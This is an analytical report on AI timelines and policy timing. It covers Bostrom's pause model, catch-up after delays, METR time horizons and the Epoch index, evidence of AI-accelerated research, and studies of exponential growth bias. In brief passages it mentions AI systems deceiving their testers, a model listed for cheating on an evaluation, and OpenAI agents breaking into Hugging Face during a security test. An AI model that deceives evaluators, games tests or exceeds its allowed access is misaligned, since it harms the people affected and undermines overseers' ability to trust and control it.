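The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom makes plausible but doesn't measure. If the finished system can deceive its testers, or is dangerous just to run, researchers may learn much less from it than he assumes. In that case the extra years of work on weaker systems would be worth more, and hurrying through them would be a mistake.

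The plan also needs someone able to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement between companies or governments, possibly with inspectors to check that large computing centres are idle. Negotiators would have to start well before the system existed. So early intervention, in the form of preparation, can make sense even under a model where a late pause is best.

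### Catch-up after a delay

People were arguing about whether to move fast early on well before Bostrom's paper. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, criticised researchers who thought that advancing AI's abilities could sometimes help with safety. It quoted one of them, Paul Christiano, who had written that holding back a useful training method would slow progress at first but lead to "faster and more abrupt change later". The worry is an overhang, a stock of unused chips, ideas or abilities that developers can exploit all at once.

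Conjecture replied that small steps taken early on an exponential curve have large effects later. Some commenters on the post answered, in line with the delay formulas, that compounding does not magnify the effect of these steps on the deadline. The remaining dispute was over how much developers catch up after a delay and whether time late on the curve is worth more than time early on it.

Suppose campaigners delay AI progress by a year now, and developers later make up half of that year. Dangerous AI still arrives six months later than it would have. But society gains a year while AI is relatively weak and loses half a year when it is powerful. If a year is worth twice as much for safety later as it is now, the gain and the loss cancel out.

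If developers make up a fraction c of a delay, the delay does good overall only if a late year is worth less than 1/c early years. The break-even value is three if they make up a third of the delay and about 1.1 if they make up nine tenths, in which case the delay would do harm even if late years were only slightly more valuable. The same calculation applies in reverse to speeding AI up now to have more time later.

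There are good reasons to think that time is worth more later, when safety researchers can work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, more people have joined them, and governments pay closer attention. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes this among the common arguments against slowing down, along with the claim that faster progress now may force slower progress later. But for some kinds of work, Ord's factors favor early time. For example, a year that officials spend hiring and training their first AI testers could be worth more early, since everything the testers do afterwards depends on it.

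The amount of catch-up is harder to judge. Conjecture thinks that early advances also attract money, which pays for further advances. If so, a delay might slow later progress too, with no loss from catch-up to offset the gain. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. Only a small circle knew about it for a few years, and Conjecture believes that this slowed progress drastically. A commenter asked for evidence of this. Neither side gave a measurement of how much of a delay is later lost to catch-up.

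The effect of a delay probably depends on what it stops. If developers stop large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, they can start again from a much stronger position. If the delay also slows chip production, developers will have fewer new chips to help them catch up.

### Keeping options open

Option value is what a person gains by leaving a choice open until they know more. Imagine a company that is deciding whether to release an open-weight model. There is an 80% chance that the model is harmless, in which case the release brings benefits worth 10. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and then the release does damage worth 30. On average, releasing it now is worth

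0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. The company would then release the model only if it were harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. The company should wait, even though releasing the model immediately would do more good than harm on average.

If the company could recall a dangerous model after it had done damage worth only 3, releasing now would be worth 7.4, slightly more than waiting. The case for restraint in this example depends on the release being irreversible.

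Restraint can be hard to reverse as well. Bostrom warns that a moratorium meant to be short could turn into a permanent ban, and that a tightly enforced global agreement would leave nowhere for development to continue. A pause that comes too early might also convince people that pausing is pointless, so they refuse to pause again when it would help. Lawmakers who doubt they could repeal a rule have a reason to wait for better evidence before passing it.

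Option value therefore favours whichever step is easier to undo. A temporary limit on releases keeps more options open than either an open-weight release or a permanent ban, provided it does end. Waiting for evidence has option value only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it.

In Bostrom's last model, the planner learns about the new system's risk from tests. The planner starts by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

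These tests are crude but informative. The planner's average estimate of the risk starts at 50%. Before any safety work, a single pass would lower it to about 20%, and a single fail would raise it to about 80%. Further tests would still be poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

When the planner can test the system, the best plan is to launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that this does better on average than choosing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

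### Planning without a date

Bostrom works through cases in which a deployable system is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away. Real planners don't know which case they are in. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that they should take the whole range of possible dates seriously instead of choosing one.

His own median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Even people known for expecting it soon are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years.

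Ord thinks politicians are likely to respond badly to this uncertainty. Some will pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the experts to agree, but the experts will probably disagree until transformative AI is almost here, when only blunt and hurried responses are left. He gave a similar warning in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, where he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

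Ord advises hedging, which for governments means preparing more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, at the expense of projects that take five years or more.

Such projects lose less value than one might expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. If transformative AI would make the book useless, and the book would otherwise keep its full value, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk. He guesses that when someone's best option is a project that takes five to ten years, it would remain their best option about half the time after accounting for this risk.

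The same reasoning weakens the objection that laws are too slow to be worth starting. Under Ord's forecast, a law that takes five years to have an effect has an 80% chance of doing so in time. Under Kokotajlo's, which is for a somewhat different milestone, it would more likely than not be too late. A government that accepts Kokotajlo's forecast should put more effort into measures that work within a year or two, though the slower law could still be worth passing in case he is wrong.

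A long wait would also change what the law must address. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies and the core technology may be different, and China may have overtaken the West in chips. He recommends being less enthusiastic about plans tailored to today's circumstances. He also wants people who warn about AI to avoid claims that would discredit them if the danger took another ten years to arrive.

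## Measurements of AI progress

Researchers track the length of the tasks AI models can complete, their benchmark scores, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of developers' methods. These quantities grow at different speeds, and none of them measures danger directly, so it is not obvious which to rely on.

### Time horizons

People who call AI progress exponential usually cite METR's time horizons. METR tests AI agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the work as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. An agent tries each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.

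Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is four hours, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

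Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses and on how far back the trend goes:

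| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of period matters a lot for planning a response. The 48-fold growth estimated for a two-year response would instead be 13-fold on the trend since 2019 and nearly 300-fold on the trend since 2024. The fastest trend is also the least certain, because it covers the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for it.

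Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. The change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

METR's measurements are particularly weak for long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. It estimates a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but the uncertainty range runs from under three hours to more than twelve.

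The trend is least certain for the most recent models, which have nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. In a progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated only weeks after publishing it. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and only five of the tasks take a person that long. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case that Metavert lists under cheating. Metavert also lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a figure, but says its list should not be treated as a complete record.

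### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The professionals timed on METR's tasks are also new to them, so someone who already knew the software would finish sooner. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's job.

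If this error is a constant factor, it affects the date more than the argument. If time horizons for real work are a tenth of the measured ones, they reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or about 14 months at METR's rate since 2023. Slower growth in time horizons for real work would be a bigger problem for the exponential argument.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate the length of tasks that AI agents can complete in real work. He used company data on the work that researchers at OpenAI and Google delegate to agents. He estimates that the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew far more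 slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) partly support him. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to these figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, the 50% time horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's trend. But the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents got much better at long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable on short ones.

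This calculation is rough because it draws each curve through only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the researchers delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the figures understate the progress.

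The more relevant time horizon depends on the danger. A criminal who can try again after each failure may need only occasional success, so the fast-growing 50% figure is more relevant. A company that wants to leave agents in charge of its research needs reliability, so the slower-growing 80% figure is a better guide. Neither figure is much of a guide to the danger from biological weapons. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

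### The same progress on different scales

Progress looks quite different on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in roughly a straight line, by 14 points a year. It reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Globaia gives the same figure for the frontier.

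So time horizons grow exponentially and the index grows linearly, although both track many of the same models. The mathematics behind the two measures explains why. Epoch AI uses a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are

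e^(a(C − D))

where a is a constant for each benchmark. On METR's curve, the odds are (h/t)^b. Taking logarithms gives a(C − D) for the index and b(ln h − ln t) for the time horizon. The index score therefore plays the same part as the logarithm of the time horizon, and if one rises in a straight line, the other grows exponentially.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, which is close to METR's figure of 131.

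A third scale is the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The table shows an imaginary model family whose time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 131 days. In this example, b is 1 and each doubling adds five index points.

| Months passed | Time horizon | Index points gained | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 11% |
| 13 | 8 hours | 15 | 50% |
| 26 | 64 hours | 30 | 89% |
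| 39 | 512 hours | 45 | 98% |

The same AI progress is exponential when measured in hours, linear in index points and S-shaped in percentages. Before testing whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

The choice of scale doesn't change a deadline. If AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 64 hours, the imaginary family reaches that horizon after 26 months on any of the three scales. But the choice does affect the claim that people will see nothing wrong until late. The pond looks empty at the deadline because harm is proportional to the area of the leaves. If the harm from AI grew in proportion to index points instead, people would see it build steadily, as with the plant that spreads at a constant rate.

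When a danger depends on one particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, the natural measure is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Under the same assumptions, a model's success rate on that task rises from 1% to 50% in about 29 months. Testers who run the task hundreds of times can therefore detect the danger more than two years before a model succeeds half the time. They would need to act on the early successes, though, because an attacker with enough attempts can do damage at a success rate of 1%.

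### What growing inputs buy

According to Globaia, the computing power that developers use to train AI grows about five-fold a year, doubling about every five months. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Multiplying the two gives growth in effective computing power of between 15-fold and 300-fold a year. The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. The low estimates come from studies of how efficiently language models learn from text. The high ones track how much computing power developers need to match an existing ability, and latecomers can copy methods or train on the output of stronger models. The high estimates are relevant to a regulator who worries about small developers catching up, but they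 are a poor guide to how fast the leading models improve.

Fast-growing inputs do not guarantee fast-growing results. Toby Ord makes this point in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using an early scaling law from OpenAI. In that law, a language model's error in predicting text is proportional to computing power raised to the −0.05 power. Halving the error therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. If computing power grew five-fold a year and methods did not improve, that would take almost nine years. Exponential growth in computing power may produce only steady gains in ability.

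One reply is that error in predicting text is a poor measure of ability. A slightly better prediction can be the difference between a working program and a broken one, and a small gain in accuracy can double the length of task a model completes, as the calculation of reliability over many steps showed. Ord's account of steady gains and METR's account of exponential gains can both be correct, since a steady rise in the logarithm of the time horizon is exponential growth in the time horizon itself.

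His point matters more for the future of the trend than for its shape. If each year's gain takes five times as much computing power as the last, the gain five years from now will take 3,125 times as much as this year's. Better chips and methods would cover part of that increase, and the rest would have to be paid for. This is why Whitfill and colleagues expect time horizons to grow more slowly once spending growth slows.

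### Exponential growth or an S-curve

A trend that depends on ever more money, electricity and chips can't continue forever. Could we tell from the data if it were starting to slow?

When a standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling, it is only one doubling time behind the pure exponential. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 extends from about half the central estimate to more than double it. So progress could be halfway to the ceiling, with its growth rate already cut in half, and one model's result would barely show it. Results from several models over a year or two would show the slowdown more clearly, if the tests could still measure those models.

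METR saw no sign of a slowdown in its data, so it did not fit an S-curve. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is good evidence about the past six years but weak evidence about where the ceiling is.

People could also mistake a test's limits for the limits of AI. If only five of the test's tasks take a person more than 16 hours, measured progress will slow near that length regardless of what the models can do.

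People who expect the trend to continue often accept that any one method follows an S-curve, but argue that a new method takes over when the old one levels off. Their usual example is computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, while the cost of a calculation kept falling.

AI development has recently shifted at least once from one kind of model to another that improves faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Since then the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Someone extrapolating only from the older kind of model would have predicted less than half of the progress that followed.

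A new method has kept AI progress on trend before, but that doesn't guarantee another will. Part of the gain from reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Developers could quickly increase the computing power they used for it because it started as a small share of their total. Once it is a large share, it can only grow about as fast as the total. Staying on trend would then require another new method to arrive in time, and nobody can predict from past progress when one will be invented.

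Governments should plan for the trend to continue for a few more doublings, but not assume that it will. We can't tell from early data whether progress will level off before AI becomes dangerous, so this uncertainty is not a good reason to delay action.

### Whether progress is speeding up

If AI systems help to build better ones, the growth rate could rise. Epoch AI found that its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that the growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. It links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Three of the four measures it examined sped up, and two straight lines with different slopes fitted the data best. That pattern suggests that a new method raised the growth rate once, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it.

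The trend may have become steeper again in 2026. The best score on the index rose 11.5 points in five months, from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, while the earlier trend would have added about six. This is weak evidence, because the comparison uses only two models and each score has a margin of error of around three points. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a smaller change. According to iXBT, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend.

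Stronger evidence came from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). If that share is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

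A lasting 1.9-fold increase would cut the time left until any threshold almost in half, a far larger effect than any policy in the table of delays would have.

But the case has gaps. METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, so its speed is a poor guide to the whole frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the evidence "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster",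 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Other signs of acceleration are weaker than they sound. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these quick answers very weak evidence. Even if each person were 12 times as productive at some parts of the job, the company could still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using this figure and assuming the new code was as good as the old, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that AI had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

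OpenAI's figures show that people are still needed for parts of its research. Its agents succeed on 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of launching them and 25% of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Its researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on the early stages of training said they had developed ideas with an AI agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* observes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster.

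People disagree about what comes next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. In its September report, OpenAI expected that computing power and the tasks hardest to automate would become the limits on progress.

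According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. In his model, runaway growth requires the time between generations of AI systems to shrink towards zero, but developers have to train and test each new system, which takes time even if AI does all the thinking. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which is quick but still a pace of weeks or months. Work on the models may also have overlapped, in which case a full cycle takes longer than the gaps between them.

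The evidence so far supports a faster exponential better than it supports runaway growth. The difference may hardly matter to someone who needs two years to respond, because at Anthropic's recent pace the models would advance as much in those two years as they used to in almost four.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this discussion focuses on the wrong stage. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It distinguishes between inventing better methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. They argue that fast progress in methods does not change society equally fast, because the later stages have their own speed limits.

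Narayanan and Kapoor give electricity as one example. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned buildings and reorganised work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but mostly so rarely that their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

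They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One cause was that the tool treated antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis, so it sometimes detected sepsis only after a doctor had. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators careful. Benchmarks rarely reveal such problems because passing a test, such as the bar exam, is different from doing the job.

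They therefore doubt that a sudden loss of control is likely. They distinguish intelligence from power and argue that people decide how much power to give an AI system. Companies can limit what the system can access, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions, as they already do with other risky machinery. To stop misuse, they would rather strengthen the targets' defenses than rely on the model to refuse. For example, an AI model cannot detect whether the person requesting a marketing email is a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

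"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience, meaning a society better able to cope with harm that nobody can predict precisely. It recommends better cyber defences, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be normal. Pre-emptive restrictions, such as limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, could do harm if the danger is exaggerated. They would concentrate power, reduce competition and make everyone depend on a few systems that could all fail in the same way.

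The records from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work. If Naam's estimates are right, agents that score extremely well on tests still can't reliably do 20 minutes of ordinary research at the companies that built them. One would also expect the wide variation between kinds of work at OpenAI if each use needs its own engineering and experience.

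In at least some places, AI adoption has been faster than historical examples of technologies taking decades to spread would suggest. According to iXBT, the work OpenAI's agents do per researcher each day rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days during 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, making up a larger share of the total. Revenue also started from a small base, and a hospital can buy AI without reorganising its work around it.

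Some dangers do not depend on wide adoption, and these pose a harder problem for the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The danger arose inside the company developing the agents, so slow adoption by hospitals or factories offered no protection. AI research is also the field with the fewest barriers to adopting AI, so the limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would do little to slow recursive self-improvement within a few companies. Nor do criminals need regulators' approval to use AI tools.

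The incident also prompted a response, which counts in favour of their view. OpenAI reports that its staff's work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after July. A resilient system depends on this kind of learning from limited failures, which works as long as the failures stay limited.

Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme also requires early action, because hospitals need years to replace insecure software and governments need years to train specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with advocates of early restrictions more about what to do in advance than about whether to do anything.

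In the delay formula, resilience raises the threshold X instead of lowering the level or slowing the growth. If better defences let society cope with AI attackers whose time horizon is twice as long, they delay the danger by one doubling time, or 131 days at METR's rate since 2023. To delay it for longer, defences have to improve as quickly as the attackers' tools. Defenders who use the newest models might manage this, but a one-off programme of repairs would not be enough.

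## Whether people underestimate exponential growth

The case for acting early assumes that people misread exponential growth, and so see no danger in a pond that is 3% covered. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s. For AI, we can also compare what forecasters predicted with what happened.

### Experiments with ponds and epidemics

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that people who extend an exponential series by intuition treat it as roughly linear. Researchers call this tendency exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Timmers later ran three experiments using the familiar example of duckweed spreading over a pond, and people still made the same mistake. Having more data points did not improve their extrapolations.

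*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reviews later studies, which found that even people with mathematical training and people with a financial reason to be accurate underestimate exponential growth. Those who reasoned most linearly were especially confident in their forecasts.

In most of this research, people estimate how large something will become. Policymakers also need to know how much a measure would help. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) put that question to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom were studying science, engineering or mathematics. The students answered online in late March 2020, while the country's schools and most of its shops were closed, and the researchers asked them not to use calculators.

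The students read about a country where a disease had 974 cases and the number was growing by 26% a day. Measures such as handwashing and social distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day. Some students estimated how many cases the measures would prevent in 30 days, and others estimated how long the measures would delay the millionth case. Schonger and Sele also gave some students the growth as daily rates and others as the matching doubling times of three and eight days.

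| Growth given as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases avoided | 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided | 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily rate | Days gained | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained | 50 | 50 | 36% |

When growth was expressed as a daily rate, the median student underestimated the number of cases avoided by a factor of about 115. Expressing it as a doubling time reduced the error to a factor of 12. When the question was about time instead of cases, the median answer was roughly right.

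The time question is easier because it needs only simple arithmetic. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which is 30 days if cases double every three days and 80 days if they double every eight. To answer the question about cases, a student has to double 974 ten times.

The students did allow for some compounding. Those who saw daily rates gave a median answer of 15,000 when asked how many cases there would be after 30 days of growth at 26% a day. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600, and the correct answer is about a million. At 9% a day the error was much smaller, with a median answer of 5,000 against a correct answer of 13,000.

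The fast-growing disease doubled ten times in those 30 days, and the slow one fewer than four times. At METR's rate since 2023, the time horizon of AI doubles four times in 17 months and about ten times in three and a half years. If people make similar errors about AI, their forecasts would be off by a small factor at 17 months but could be very wrong at three and a half years.

### Cases avoided and time gained

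This experiment is directly relevant to judging the value of small reductions in growth. Suppose the measures had cut daily growth only from 26% to 25%. After 30 days the country would have about 212,000 fewer cases, a fifth of the total, and it would reach a million cases just one day later. Both figures are correct, but measures that sound very valuable in terms of cases avoided sound hardly worthwhile in terms of days gained.

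People who say that small changes have large effects on an exponential curve are usually thinking of the level reached by a given date, which most people would badly underestimate. If AI becomes dangerous at some threshold, though, the relevant figure is the time taken to reach it, and the median student judged time fairly well. The bias is therefore a better argument for early action where harm grows in proportion to the level, as it does in an epidemic.

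The time results are only partly reassuring. More than a third of the students underestimated the time gained even when given doubling times. News reports also tend to give the latest level or growth rate, so readers have to convert it into a date themselves.

Schonger and Sele also asked the students whether other people's answers would be too low, too high or about right. They found that even students who knew about the bias drastically underestimated the growth.

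### Correcting the mistake

Lammers and his co-authors tested whether a correction changes people's views on policy. They ran three studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they rose too slowly. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%, conservatives more than liberals. The true figures were already public, so participants weren't predicting anything.

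In the second study, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, although the warning removed only part of the bias. They also supported social distancing more than the other participants did.

In the third study, participants forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, but half also had to write down four intermediate guesses, for dates three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

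Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with German political science students in November 2020. They expected a weaker bias, because these students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months, but the bias was about as strong as in the earlier study. Students who were told to double the number every three days, and who could note the intermediate steps, gave estimates 142% higher on average than those without help.

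The effect on policy views was less convincing. Approval rose significantly for contact restrictions, but not for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or hybrid teaching. If the four results were independent, chance alone would produce at least one this strong about one time in seven. But contact restrictions are the closest of the four to the social distancing that Lammers and his co-authors asked about, and the study had only 124 usable responses, so it could easily have missed small effects. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10–15% of the American participants clicked through without reading properly, which would have inflated the earlier estimates.

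The "correct" answers in the forecasting studies assume that the virus keeps doubling every three days. An American who guessed low in March 2020 may have miscalculated, or may have expected the lockdowns to slow the spread.

That ambiguity is much worse for AI. In these experiments the researchers told people how fast the disease was growing, or at least gave them two figures to work it out from. People who disagree about AI disagree about which quantity to follow, how long its growth will last and where the danger starts, and teaching them about compounding won't settle those disagreements. The participants were also students and online workers giving quick answers, whereas a minister has staff who can do the calculations. A rise in support also doesn't show that a policy is good, since a better grasp of exponential growth could raise support for a useless measure too.

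There is also fairly little research on the bias outside finance. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, searched five databases for studies of how people judge the growth of diseases and kept 11 of the 365 separate publications they found.

### The smoke-filled room

People can also fail to act on a danger they have noticed. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. When three ordinary students sat together, five of the eight groups never reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as those who were alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups.

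Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, used this experiment in a 2017 essay to argue that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thinks people in the smoky room stay put because they are afraid of looking frightened. A fire alarm is usually weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that leaving won't be embarrassing. He expects no event in AI to have the same effect before it is too late, so he thinks people waiting for one should act now.

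Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people see that others are calm and conclude that there is no danger. If that is also why people don't act on AI, a few respected experts who say they are worried could change many minds. But if embarrassment is what holds people back, they may agree with the experts in private and still do nothing.

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but disputes the role of the alarm. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to leave. She suspects alarms work partly because they wake people up and partly because an authority has already decided that everyone must go outside.

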